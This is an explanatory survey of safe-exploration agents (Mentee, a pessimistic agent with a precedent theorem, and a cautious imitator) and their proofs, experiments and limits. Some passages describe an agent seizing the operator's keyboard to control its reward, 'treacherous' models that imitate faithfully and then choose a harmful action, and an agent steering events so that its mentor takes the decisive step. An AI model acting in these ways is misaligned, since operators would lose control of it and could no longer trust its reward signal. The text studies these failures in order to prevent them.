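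The second theorem measures both values from the history that Mentee has produced. If Mentee has already driven the vehicle off a bridge, the mentor couldn't earn anything from there either, so Mentee still matches the mentor by this measure. Like asymptotic optimality, the theorem therefore ignores past losses. It also gives no rate at which Mentee catches up with the mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, replace the information formula with a preset schedule of handovers to one or more mentors, and obtain a rate at which the agent catches up with the best of them. They also compare values from the agent's own history.

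### The experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps, and compared it with Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq. Each cell had a 0.2 probability of containing a trap and the same probability of containing a dispenser. Dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with a probability of 0.75. A trap gave a reward of −30 at every step, forever. The mentor used the locations of the traps to avoid them, and otherwise moved at random.

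All the agents used a discount factor of 0.99 and planned six steps ahead. They initially considered each cell equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. Mentee also had to learn the mentor's policy. It assumed that in each cell the mentor chose uniformly from some set of allowed directions. Four directions give 15 possible non-empty sets per cell, so Mentee began with $15^{100}$ equally likely mentor policies, or about 391 bits to learn.

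Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and the three other agents. Those three kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor on 6.7% of its steps (± 2.5 percentage points). The published results use one random seed, but Cohen and colleagues report that several other seeds gave similar results.

The penalty is so large that a single trapped run out of 20 lowers the average reward by 1.5 per step, twice the reward from a dispenser. The comparison with the three rivals therefore mostly measures which agents fell into traps. Beating the mentor is more informative, because the mentor could not fall into a trap by construction. If ordinary cells gave no reward, Mentee can't have spent more than about 2.5% of its steps in traps, because the dispensers could not have made up for a larger share.

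Mentee could outperform the mentor because it remembered where a dispenser was and went back, while the mentor wandered on. Cohen and colleagues describe the mentor as weak, which is true of its reward, but its random walk helped Mentee by covering the safe cells fairly thoroughly. A competent mentor that always went straight to the same dispenser would have shown Mentee much less of the grid. However, the mentor sometimes led Mentee away from a dispenser when Mentee deferred, and shortcuts in the planner slowed its return.

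The test covered only dangers that the agent could foresee. Mentee knew from the start that traps existed and how large a loss they caused, and it gave every unknown cell a one-in-four chance of containing one. The expected loss from entering such a cell was then about 40 times the expected gain, so Mentee had a strong reason to stay out until the mentor had been there. A plain Bayes-optimal agent would have had the same reason, but the experiment didn't include one. The experiment shows that the deferral rule works as intended in a small world the agent can model correctly, with a mentor who makes no dangerous mistakes. It's weak evidence of how the rule would work with human mentors or unfamiliar dangers.

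### Safe exploration doesn't make the agent safe

Cohen and colleagues concede that Mentee has no overall safety guarantee. Its exploration is safe if the mentor is, but when it exploits its beliefs, poor generalization may still lead to its destruction.

Suppose that a vehicle's mentor drives fast on dry roads and slowly on ice. Mentee has seen that speed earns reward on dry roads, but it has never seen what speed does on ice. If the world-models with the most weight treat all roads alike, Mentee will speed up on the first icy road where it doesn't defer to the mentor. A human learner would probably suspect that ice is dangerous because the mentor always slows down there. Mentee can't draw this inference, because it updates its beliefs about the environment and about the mentor separately. It learns that the mentor slows down on ice, but doesn't treat this as evidence that ice is dangerous.

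Besides generalizing poorly, Mentee can take dangerous risks on its own, because a Bayes-optimal policy includes any exploration that looks worth the risk. In the previous section's example, an agent that believed action 1 had a 10% chance of destroying it still preferred trying the action to never trying it. With the same beliefs, Mentee would sooner or later take action 1 itself, even if the mentor never did. The claim that Mentee explores safely is therefore true only of the steps on which it defers to the mentor, and by the first theorem the fraction of such steps tends to zero.

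The pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter and the "Golden Handcuffs" agent of Ebtekar and Cohen still use a mentor, but they also make their own decisions more cautiously, and their guarantees cover those decisions too.

All these agents depend on the mentor staying safe in situations the mentor didn't create. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that a mentor who takes over must start from wherever other policies have led, and that how feasibly mentors can avoid ever causing a bad event under those conditions has yet to be studied. A driving instructor with a spotless record may have no safe option if the car hands over control at 150 km/h just before a bend. Mentee makes the mentor's task harder than it needs to be because it defers when it expects to learn, which isn't necessarily when it needs rescuing.

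Mentors are also expensive, and Plaut (2025) objects in *Learning When Not to Learn* that a capable one may be too costly or impractical at scale. Plaut studies agents that can abstain from acting when an input looks unfamiliar, but proves that if every input is far from anything familiar, there is no safe way to find out where acting would be worthwhile, and sublinear regret is impossible. For Mentee, the cost of a mentor is easiest to justify where a trained person would be present anyway, such as a safety driver in a test vehicle.

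### Parents and children

Cohen and colleagues end their paper by comparing the problem with how people raise children, and they would like more theory about this kind of "parenting." For years, parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic in the respects that matter. They can accept a broken arm, which heals, but not a broken neck. By the time the child grows up, her beliefs should be accurate enough that she never mistakes a fatal unknown for a harmless one.

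A commenter on the forum post made a similar comparison to toddlers, who would investigate electrical sockets, moving vehicles and poisonous plants if nobody stopped them. Most toddlers grow into capable adults, which the commenter took as some evidence that protected exploration can teach enough. The commenter warned against taking the idea too seriously, since it leaves out a lot about human development.

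The comparison supports a rather different approach from Mentee's. Parents mostly lock the cupboard and let the child explore the rest of the kitchen herself, rather than acting in her place. This makes the ergodicity assumption roughly true for a while. Unlike deferring, it also lets the child discover things her parents would never have tried. But the parents have to recognise which cupboards are dangerous, an ability Mentee's mentor doesn't need.

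The standard for leaving home is also very high. If an adult meets a thousand tempting but fatal unknowns in her life and has a 0.1% chance of misjudging each one, she has about a 37% chance of surviving them all. Humanity can survive such odds because it consists of many people, and the survivors can learn from the others' mistakes. A single agent in an environment without resets has no other agents to carry on after it makes a fatal mistake.

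## Acting on the worst credible case

When Mentee acts for itself, it will still take a dangerous gamble if the odds look good enough. Cohen and Hutter keep the mentor and make the agent's own decisions pessimistic. Their agent scores each policy by the lowest value any credible world-model gives it, then follows the policy with the highest score. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event from a very broad class, which can include catastrophes its designers don't know how to describe.

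### Which world-models count as credible

At each step the agent ranks its world-models by their current Bayesian weights and keeps them, starting from the top, until they hold more than a share $\beta$ of the total. The designers choose $\beta$, which lies between 0 and 1. (In the formula for Mentee, the same letter stood for the probability of deferring.) The models the agent keeps form the credible set $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$, which is always finite. It ignores the rest and follows the policy

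$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t^\beta} V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})$$

An agent with a $\beta$ of 0.95 is "95% pessimistic".

For example, suppose a delivery vehicle can take its usual road, which is worth 0.6 in every model, or a mountain road that it has never driven. It has four models of the mountain road:

| Model | Weight | Value of the mountain road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.9 |
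| B | 25% | 0.8 |
| C | 12% | 0.1 |
| D | 3% | 0 |

The average value of the mountain road is about 0.75, so a Bayes-optimal agent takes it. An 80% pessimistic agent does too, because it keeps only models A and B, whose worst value for the road is 0.8. A 95% pessimistic agent also keeps model C, under which the mountain road is worth 0.1, so it stays on the usual road. If it later sees its mentor drive over the mountain without trouble, models C and D lose weight and the agent may start to take the mountain road.

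### When the agent asks its mentor

A pessimistic agent would have little reason to try anything unfamiliar on its own, so it depends on the mentor to show it more of the world. Like Mentee, it has beliefs about the mentor's policy and updates them whenever the mentor acts. At each step it samples one mentor-model and one world-model in proportion to their weights, and calculates the value $X$ of following that mentor-model in that world. It then compares $X$ with $Y$, the worst-case value of its own best policy.

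The agent defers to the mentor if $X > Y + Z$, where $Z$ is a fresh positive random number, for instance drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. If $X$ is 0.7 and $Y$ is 0.5, the agent defers when $Z$ is below 0.2, which happens with probability 10%. Because $Z$ can be arbitrarily small, the agent sometimes defers even when the mentor's advantage is slight. $Z$ can also be more than 1, so the agent sometimes acts for itself however good the mentor looks, and therefore also learns what its own policy leads to.

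There is one exception, the *zero condition*. If every policy has a worst case of zero ($Y = 0$), the agent always defers.

Rohin Shah pointed out in a comment on Cohen's forum post about the agent that this rule makes the agent call on the mentor in new situations without a separate novelty detector. In an unfamiliar situation, the agent's credible models disagree about what its own actions would lead to, so its worst-case value drops. The value it expects from the mentor doesn't depend on the worst case, so the mentor looks better by comparison.

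### Catching up with the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that, despite its pessimism, the agent has Mentee's two guarantees for any $\beta$ below 1: in the limit its policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. Like Mentee's, these guarantees don't cover past losses or set a deadline. Shah's summary says that the agent queries the mentor finitely many times, which is more than the theorem guarantees. Only queries due to the zero condition are sure to stop.

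The proof first shows that, with probability 1, each model in the long run either loses all its weight or makes the same predictions as the true environment for the policy the agent follows. After some time, the credible set contains only models of the second kind, so even the most pessimistic of them gives the agent's policy nearly its true value.

The mentor's policy cannot be better by 0.1 infinitely often. If it were, the agent would sometimes draw the true world-model and the true mentor-model together, because both keep some weight, and it would then notice the advantage and defer. It would also sometimes defer for $k$ steps in a row, for any $k$. Its credible models would therefore come to predict accurately what happens if the mentor takes $k$ steps and the agent then takes over. If this were better than the agent's own plan, the agent would already have chosen it, because it picks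 the policy with the highest worst-case value and its worst-case values are now nearly correct. The mentor's advantage would therefore have to come from rewards more than $k$ steps away, for every $k$. But with a discount factor of 0.9, all the rewards beyond the next 22 steps are worth less than 0.1 in total, so they cannot account for the advantage.

### The precedent theorem

In Cohen and Hutter's paper, an event $E$ is a set of histories that end with an action, and it happens at step $t$ if the history up to and including $a_t$ belongs to the set. For example, the event "the vehicle drives onto the frozen lake" contains every history whose last action steers the vehicle onto the ice. In the theorem about asymptotically optimal agents, by contrast, an event was a set of infinite histories.

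For each event there is a copy of the true environment $\mu$, called $\mu_E$, that behaves exactly like $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Let $w$ be the prior weight of $\mu$, and let $c$ be the weight of the copy relative to it, so the copy starts with a weight of $cw$. The "Probably Respecting Precedent Theorem" says that if the copy is in the agent's model class, then

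$$P(\text{the agent is never the first to cause } E) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}$$

With at least this probability, either $E$ never happens or the mentor takes the action that first makes it happen. The designers can bring this probability as close to 1 as they like by choosing $\beta$ close enough to 1.

The proof relies on $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ making the same predictions until $E$ happens. Bayes' rule therefore keeps the ratio between their weights at $c$, no matter how much data the agent collects.

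Suppose the copy's current weight is above $1-\beta$. The models outside the credible set have a total weight below $1-\beta$, so the copy must be in the set. Any policy whose next action would cause $E$ has a value of 0 under the copy, so its worst-case value is also 0. If some other policy has a worst-case value above 0, the agent prefers that one. If none does, the zero condition applies and the mentor chooses the action. Either way, the agent doesn't cause $E$ itself.

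This protection can fail only if the copy's weight falls to $1-\beta$ or below, which means the weight of the true model $\mu$ has fallen to $(1-\beta)/c$ or below. By the martingale argument used for Thompson sampling, the probability that the true model's weight ever falls to a fraction $1/k$ of its starting value is at most $1/k$. Here the fraction is $(1-\beta)/(cw)$, so the protection fails with at most that probability.

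The copy works much like the punishing environment in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, but that prior had to make the agent nearly certain it would be punished. A pessimistic agent can have a reasonable prior and still be deterred by a very unlikely punishment, because it doesn't discount a credible model for having little weight.

### How pessimistic the agent has to be

Suppose that $w$ is 0.001 and $c$ is 0.01, so the copy starts with a weight of one in 100,000. If the designers accept a 1% chance of failure, they have to allow for a hundredfold drop in the true model's weight:

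$$1-\beta \;\le\; 0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.001 = 10^{-7}$$

The agent can then ignore at most one ten-millionth of its beliefs, which makes it 99.99999% pessimistic.

A value of 0.01 for $c$ is generous. In the forum post, Cohen notes that less simple events need a higher $\beta$. Under a prior like AIXI's, each additional bit needed to describe the event halves $c$, and 0.01 corresponds to less than seven bits. With the same $w$ and the same 1% tolerance, the requirement becomes extreme very quickly:

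| Extra bits to describe the event | Relative weight $c$ | Largest allowed $1-\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about $8 \times 10^{-3}$ | about $8 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 20 | about $10^{-6}$ | about $10^{-11}$ |
| 100 | about $8 \times 10^{-31}$ | about $8 \times 10^{-36}$ |
| 1,000 | about $9 \times 10^{-302}$ | about $9 \times 10^{-307}$ |

Cohen's example of an event worth preventing is "Everyone is probably about to be dead". He points out that the designers don't have to define the event formally. To choose the model class, they only need an upper bound on how hard the event is to compute. To choose $\beta$, they also need a lower bound on $c$, which requires some idea of how long the definition would be.

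The other factor, $w$, is easier to improve. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor control the agent for a long initial period and using the resulting weights as the new prior. If this raised $w$ from 0.001 to 0.5, the allowed $1-\beta$ in the worked case would rise from one in ten million to one in 20,000. But watching the mentor can't distinguish the true environment from models that differ from it only after actions the mentor never takes. It therefore doesn't raise $c$, and it may not raise $w$ as far as 0.5.

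The proof establishes more than the theorem states, because the protection fails only if the true model's weight falls too far, and that condition is the same for every event. With a $1-\beta$ of one in ten million, there is at least a 99% chance that the agent is never the first to cause *any* event with a relative weight of 0.01 or more. The designers don't need to list these events or divide the 1% tolerance among them.

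### Actions the mentor would never take

Cohen and Hutter derive a corollary, "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do". As $\beta$ approaches 1, the probability that the agent never takes an action to which the mentor's policy gives zero probability approaches 1. The mentor never takes such an action, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably isn't the first to take one, so probably neither ever does.

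The corollary is strong for a mentor with strict rules, such as a program that can't issue certain commands. It is much weaker for a person, who may have a tiny chance of pressing almost any key by mistake. If every action has a nonzero probability, the corollary doesn't rule any of them out.

Another corollary is that unprecedented events are not useful to the agent for getting reward. With at least the probability given in the theorem, a policy that is about to cause such an event has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent has no reason to work towards the event, for example by disabling something that prevents it.

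The most worrying case is an agent that takes control of its own reward, which researchers call *wireheading*. Suppose an operator rates the agent's work by typing a number on a keyboard. The data fit both a world-model in which reward depends on how satisfied the operator is and one in which it depends on which keys someone presses. If the second model is right, the agent could get the maximum reward by seizing the keyboard.

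Suppose the keyboard model has a weight of 80% and the satisfaction model 20%. Honest work is worth 0.7 under both, while seizing the keyboard is worth 1 under the first and 0 under the second. A Bayesian agent expects 0.8 from seizing the keyboard, so it does that. A 90% pessimistic agent keeps both models, so seizing the keyboard has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent keeps working honestly. Cohen thinks this takes much less pessimism than the theorem would require for an event like everyone's death.

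Cohen and Hutter present the wireheading argument as a motivation for pessimism and don't claim to have settled the matter. In the spirit of pessimism, they say readers should take the worrying half of the argument more seriously and expect more rigour in the reassuring half, which depends on the satisfaction model having enough weight to count as credible.

### The coin-flip example

More pessimism keeps the agent closer to precedent, but even a very pessimistic agent need not end up behaving just like its mentor. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the mentor chooses between "heads" and "tails" by tossing a fair coin. Heads brings a reward of 1 and tails a reward of 1/2. At every $\beta$, the share of heads in the agent's history stays above one half in the long run, with probability 1.

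This follows from the guarantee that the agent catches up with its mentor, whose policy is worth 3/4 at every step. The agent must therefore be worth almost 3/4 or more at every late step, including those at which it is about to choose tails. If it simply alternated between the two from then on, starting with tails, its value would be

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}$$

which is about 0.737 for a discount factor of 0.9. This is too low, so the agent has to make up for each tails with more than one heads on average.

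An observer can use this to tell the agent from the mentor. Suppose the observer is undecided at first between a fair coin and one slightly biased towards heads. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would have at most about a 1% chance of ever becoming 99% sure that the coin is biased. With the pessimistic agent, the observer is certain to become that sure eventually, provided the bias is small enough.

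The example also shows a limit of the precedent theorem. "The observer becomes 99% sure" is a simple event to compute, so a pessimistic enough agent is unlikely to cause it. Yet the event happens with probability 1, so the mentor must nearly always make the decisive toss. The agent's choices bring the count of heads just short of the threshold, the agent then holds back, and an ordinary toss by the mentor takes the count past it.

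The same thing could happen with a real danger instead of an observer's harmless opinion about a coin. The theorem makes an exception for actions the mentor takes, and a mentor who would almost never cause a disaster alone might do so from a situation the agent has created. The theorem can partly address this, because "leaving the mentor with no safe action" is also an event it can cover. Cohen makes a similar point about delayed harm. The theorem concerns actions that cause $E$ immediately, but "taking an action that will eventually cause $E$ with a probability of at least $p$" is itself an event that happens at the moment of the action. However, this event may be much harder to compute than $E$, in which case it may fall outside the class that the theorem covers.

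### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The theorem assumes that the model class contains the true environment (realizability) and also a copy of that environment for each event the designers want to prevent. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world-model that a program can run within certain limits of time and memory. Each copy runs the true environment and checks for the event at every step, so it still fits in the class if a program can do this check within slightly tighter limits. For instance, a class of all polynomial-time models protects against every event that a program can recognise in polynomial time.

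The assumption about rewards is easier to satisfy because the designers control it. The agent must consider a reward of 0 possible, but the rewards it receives must always stay above some fixed positive number. Otherwise the worst-case value of every policy could stay at 0, and the agent might defer forever. Cohen notes that violating this assumption would affect only the performance results, not the safety theorem.

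As with Mentee, the mentor must avoid the catastrophe. The mentor must also be available, because the zero condition can trigger a query at any step, and if nobody answers, the theorem no longer covers what happens next.

Computation is the largest obstacle. The paper's appendix gives an algorithm for an approximate version of the agent, which examines every possible continuation of the history over the effective horizon. Even if there are only two actions, two observations and two rewards, the number of continuations over the 44-step horizon from the earlier examples is

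$$8^{44} \approx 5 \times 10^{39}$$

and the algorithm has to evaluate them under each credible model. The choice of model class can't solve this problem without creating another. A small class makes the calculation easier but probably leaves out the true environment and its copies, while the class of all computable models makes realizability plausible but puts the calculation out of reach.

The algorithm also differs slightly from the agent in the theorems. It chooses the worst model separately at each future step, whereas the formula chooses one model for the whole future. If one credible model predicts rewards of 1 and then 0, and another predicts 0 and then 1, both give a total of 1, but the algorithm calculates 0. The safety argument still works because the copy alone reduces the value of causing $E$ to zero. The performance proof covers only the formula, and the algorithm's extra pessimism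 could make the agent defer more often.

### Earlier methods that assumed the worst

Planning for the worst case is an old idea in reinforcement learning. Heger's *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (1994) introduced $\hat{Q}$-learning, an algorithm that finds policies with the lowest worst-case total cost in a Markov decision process. Under this criterion, the probability of an outcome doesn't matter as long as the outcome is possible. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.999 and nothing otherwise, while another always gives 0.1. A planner using this criterion chooses the second action.

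Such planners tend to perform badly. In experiments published in 2003, Chris Gaskett found that this degree of pessimism did more harm than good, a result Cohen and Hutter cite from a survey by García and Fernández (2015). Gaskett proposed a milder rule, which calculates an action's value as if the agent had some probability of taking the worst action instead of the best at each later step. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* describes the worst-case criterion as "typically too restrictive" and looks for a middle way between maximizing the average and avoiding all risk.

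Cohen and Hutter's agent largely avoids this problem because it takes an ordinary average over outcomes within each world-model and assumes the worst only about which credible model is right. If its credible models agree on the odds in the example above, it values the first action at 0.999 and takes it. A vehicle controlled by such an agent can accept the tiny, known risk of an accident on a familiar road and still refuse to drive onto a frozen lake when it has no good evidence about the ice.

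Earlier work also took the worst case over models. In 2005 Iyengar, and independently Nilim and El Ghaoui, constructed policies that are robust to small errors in the transition probabilities of a Markov decision process. Cohen and Hutter object that this work assumes approximate knowledge of every transition. An agent could acquire that knowledge only by visiting the failure states it is supposed to avoid.

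The method in *Towards Min Max Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, by Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues, doesn't require data from every state. It finds the sequence of actions with the best worst-case return under any dynamics and rewards that fit the data. It applies only to deterministic environments in which nearby states behave similarly, an assumption that rules out arbitrary disasters right next to a state the agent has already seen.

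These narrower settings make computation much easier. *Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* (2024) gives a learning algorithm for the worst case over a finite set of candidate models in a Markov decision process, and shows that finite sets can approximate some infinite ones. Cohen and Hutter's agent also has a finite credible set, but the models in it may depend on the whole history, so an algorithm that learns one value per state and action doesn't apply.

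### Whether so cautious an agent is useful

The precedent theorem applies to every event, harmful or not. If the mentor has never sorted a certain list or driven to a certain village, those events are unprecedented too, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent won't be the first to cause them. Taken literally, almost every event is unprecedented, because it happens at a time step that has never occurred before.

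The agent can still act because, for any fixed $\beta$, its credible set contains only finitely many models. The model in which disaster follows a first action at step 1,000,001 is rather contrived, and the agent ignores it if its weight is too small. Once the mentor has driven onto the lake and the rewards have continued, the agent can also rule out the model in which driving onto the lake ends all reward. A model in which doing so is fatal only in March may survive, and whether it stops the agent depends on its weight. So $\beta$ determines how similar a new action must be to earlier ones before the agent will take it.

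An agent that only did what its mentor does would be hard to justify over one that imitates the mentor. Cohen and Hutter therefore argue informally, in Appendix D of their paper, that the pessimistic agent would do better than a human mentor. They reason that an agent with no pessimism is close to optimal by definition, because it acts on its single most probable model. Since people are not close to optimal, this agent should outperform them at most tasks. Somewhat pessimistic agents should still do modestly better than people, unless performance drops suddenly as pessimism increases.

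They suggest asking how often people fail to notice and exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real, given what those people have observed, since a 99% pessimistic agent could act on all of these patterns. Their hesitant answer is "very often", which seems right for tasks with a lot of data, such as scheduling deliveries or predicting when machines will break down.

However, the theorem requires far more than 99% pessimism. In the worked case, the agent needed to be 99.99999% pessimistic to avoid one very simple kind of event with 99% reliability. At that level, it can rely only on patterns with less than about one chance in ten million of being a coincidence. People probably miss some of those too, but the argument from Appendix D becomes much weaker, and it hardly applies to an event that takes a thousand bits to describe. Cohen says it isn't clear how useful the agent would be at a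 level of pessimism we could be confident in. He expects a more pessimistic agent to need more observations before it starts to act, and thinks it might never become much better than a human.

Shah compares the proposal with *impact measures*, which penalise an agent for changing its surroundings. He thinks it is unclear whether either method can rule out every catastrophe without using any information about what people value, and still be useful enough to replace other methods. He adds that an agent with a safe $\beta$ may always defer. The performance theorem rules this out for any $\beta$ below 1, but it gives no deadline, so the agent may defer for longer than anyone is willing to wait.

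The theorem only gives a sufficient level of pessimism, so a lower one may be enough in practice. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* describes how a team mentored by Cohen tested a simpler pessimistic agent. The agent estimates a range of possible long-term rewards for each action, without using world-models, and judges the action by a value near the bottom of the range. On a grid surrounded by cliffs, where stepping over the edge meant zero reward forever, the agent earned more than its mentor, stopped asking for help and never fell. But the mentor was easy to beat because it moved at random within the safe area, and the precedent theorem doesn't cover an agent of this design.

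Research on trained systems also suggests that a single fixed level of caution is inefficient. *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning* found in simulated control tasks that the best degree of optimism varies between tasks and during learning. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the agent's caution according to the uncertainty of its safety critic, a learned estimate of how dangerous an action is. This reduced safety violations by about 40% with equal or better rewards. These agents still commit violations, which is acceptable in a simulator but not when the first violation cannot be undone.

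To make his own agent tractable, Cohen suggests replacing the search over all credible models with an adversary. The adversary would search for a simple world-model that fits all past observations but in which the agent's plan would go badly. This would take much less computation than listing every model, but it would protect the agent only from the dangers the adversary finds. Cohen thinks one of the main reasons to doubt the approach is that there may be no practical approximation that preserves the safety results.

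## Imitating the mentor instead of seeking reward

The pessimistic agent needs so much caution because its search for reward can lead to actions its mentor would never consider. An imitation learner instead watches the mentor and tries to choose each action as often as the mentor would. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) constructs an imitator for environments without resets and bounds the probability that the imitator causes an event the mentor would have been unlikely to cause.

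### How one early error leads to others

In imitation learning, the program usually studies records of the mentor at work and then acts alone. Once it acts alone, a small error can have large consequences. If a car drifts towards the kerb, where the mentor never drove, the records don't show how to recover. Another error is then more likely, and it takes the car even further from anything in the records.

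Cohen and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell for tasks of $T$ steps. If the imitator errs at a rate of $\varepsilon$ in the situations the mentor reaches, the bound on its errors in the situations it reaches itself is $T^2\varepsilon$. With one error per 10,000 actions and a task of 100 steps, the bound is 1 error, compared with 0.01 if errors didn't lead to further errors.

Earlier theory dealt with unrecoverable mistakes by assuming the agent could reset its environment. An accurate simulator could provide resets, but some environments are too hard to simulate. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sales representative who writes to potential clients. With real clients, resets aren't available either, because nobody can restart the relationship.

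Their imitator therefore never finishes training. It can query the mentor at any step, and it moves gradually from mostly watching to mostly acting.

### Underestimating every action

Like Mentee, the imitator has weighted models of the mentor's policy and updates them whenever the mentor acts. But it needs no world-models, because it only has to predict the mentor.

At each step it ranks these mentor-models by weight. It keeps a model if the model's weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, so it never keeps more than $1/\alpha$ models. It then takes each action $a$ with the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it:

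$$\pi^I(a \mid h_{<t}) = \min_{\pi \,\in\, \text{kept models}} \pi(a \mid h_{<t})$$

Unless the models agree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. The imitator uses the remainder, $\theta_t$, as its probability of querying the mentor, who then chooses the action.

For example, suppose that a car is behind a slow lorry and the imitator has three models of its mentor:

| | Weight | Slow down | Keep speed | Overtake | Query |
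|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | |
| Model B | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | |
| Model C | 10% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | |
| Imitator, $\alpha = 0.2$ | | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Imitator, $\alpha = 0.05$ | | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 |

The imitator drops model C when $\alpha$ is 0.2 and keeps all three models when $\alpha$ is 0.05. In both cases it never overtakes on its own initiative, because model A assigns zero probability to the mentor overtaking. An imitator that averaged the three models would overtake 2.5% of the time.

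### The bound on queries

Let $w$ be the prior weight of the mentor's true policy and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of possible actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \theta_t^3\right] \le s, \qquad s = \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

The query probability therefore goes to zero with probability 1, although the total number of queries may be infinite. The proof first bounds the sum of squared disagreements among the kept models on the steps where the imitator sees the mentor act. Since this happens only with probability $\theta_t$, each squared term gains a factor of $\theta_t$ and becomes a cube.

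A second theorem, proved with the same martingale argument as for Thompson sampling, shows that the true policy is among the kept models at every step with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. Designers should therefore set $\alpha$ well below $w$, but a lower $\alpha$ makes the imitator query for longer.

### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

As long as the true policy is among the kept models, the lowest probability any of them assigns to an action can't be higher than the mentor's own. The imitator can take the action by choosing it or by querying a mentor who chooses it, so its total probability of taking the action is at most $1+\theta_t$ times the mentor's. If the query probability $\theta_t$ is 0.1 for ten steps, no ten-step history is more than $1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$ times as likely as it would have been with the mentor acting throughout.

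This comparison requires the environment and the mentor to respond only to which actions occur, not to who chose them. For example, a passenger who grabs the wheel whenever the program is driving would violate this requirement.

Let $B$ be any event within the first $t$ steps, and let $P_M(B)$ be its probability if the mentor chooses every action. Let $G$ be the event that the true policy is always among the kept models. The main theorem bounds the probability $P_I$ that both happen when the imitator is running:

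$$P_I(B \text{ and } G) \le \frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log\dfrac{t^2 s}{27\,P_M(B)} - 3\log\log\left(1 + \dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3\,P_M(B)^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}$$

For any fixed $t$, the right-hand side goes to zero as $P_M(B)$ does, but only about as fast as $1/(\log(1/P_M(B)))^3$. It falls so slowly because the query bound holds only on average, and an extremely unlikely event could consist of exactly the histories in which the imitator queries for much longer than usual.

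Unlike earlier guarantees for imitators, the theorem does not assume any limit on how bad a single mistake can be. Cohen and colleagues argue that raising an event's probability from one in a billion to 1% is much more worrying than raising it from 1% to 2%, because people keep devastating events rare for good reasons.

### A numerical case

Suppose that there are two actions, the true policy has a weight of 1/2, and $\alpha$ is 0.005. The true policy then stays among the kept models with a probability of at least 99%, and

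$$s = 2 \times 200^3 \times 60 = 9.6 \times 10^8$$

The query bound implies that the expected number of queries in the first $t$ steps is at most $t^{2/3}s^{1/3}$, or about $986\,t^{2/3}$. This is more than one query per step until $t$ reaches nearly a billion, so the bound is uninformative before then. It limits expected queries to about 10% of all steps after $10^{12}$ steps, and to about 1% after $10^{15}$.

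The main theorem is even weaker in this case. Over 1,000 steps, its bound falls below 1 only for events that the mentor would cause with probability below about $10^{-42{,}800}$. The inequality in its proof gives a tighter bound. Since $\theta_t$ is never more than 1, each step at most doubles a history's probability, so 1,000 steps multiply it by at most $2^{1000} \approx 10^{301}$. Neither bound is useful for a risk of one in a million. A useful bound would require far fewer queries. For example, if the query probabilities never added up to more than 5 along any history, the imitator could make an event at most $e^5 \approx 148$ times as likely, and a risk of one in a million would become at most one in 6,700.

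The numbers are more meaningful for events the mentor would never cause. These events have zero probability as long as the true policy is among the kept models, so their total probability is at most $\alpha/w$, or 1% here. This resembles the pessimistic agent's corollary about actions the mentor would never take. Reducing the 1% to 0.1% requires an $\alpha$ ten times smaller, which makes the query bound a thousand times larger.

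In practice the imitator may need far fewer queries than the bound allows. Cohen and colleagues tested it in a simulated travel agency, where it recommended restaurants to three clients by choosing four yes-or-no features. A client would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. There were 531,441 possible mentor-models and $\alpha$ was $10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator made about 487 queries per run, and no client quit. A client needed a recommendation at three steps in eight, so the mentor handled about 4% of the recommendations. If all models start out equally likely, $s$ is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, so the theorem doesn't explain this result. The test was also easy because the true policy was among the possible models and the mentor's tastes never changed.

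### Models that err at a chosen moment

In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post announcing the paper, Cohen presents the imitator as a defence against *treacherous* models. Such a model predicts the mentor correctly for a long time, then predicts a harmful action when it matters. While the true policy is among the kept models, a treacherous model can make the imitator query the mentor but can't make it take an action the mentor would never take.

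A commenter objected that this could require an enormous number of queries. Suppose there are $N$ equally likely models and $N$ decisions. On most decisions, a single wrong model disagrees with all the others. On one decision, which the imitator can't identify in advance, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action and only the true model disagrees. The imitator can't tell a lone wrong model from a lone right one, so it has to query every time. The number of queries is then about $1/w$, and the commenter thought $w$ was probably below $2^{-10^{14}}$ for a human mentor.

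Cohen accepted the example and added that his own bound was worse. But he considered the situation preposterous in the real world, where early data would rule out at least half of the wrong models at a time. After that, the true model's weight relative to the treacherous ones is what matters.

Another commenter sketched a query rule that depends on this ratio, for mentors who always act the same way in the same situation and choose between two actions. If the treacherous models have a total weight of at most $\varepsilon$ and the true model at least $\delta$, the number of queries is roughly

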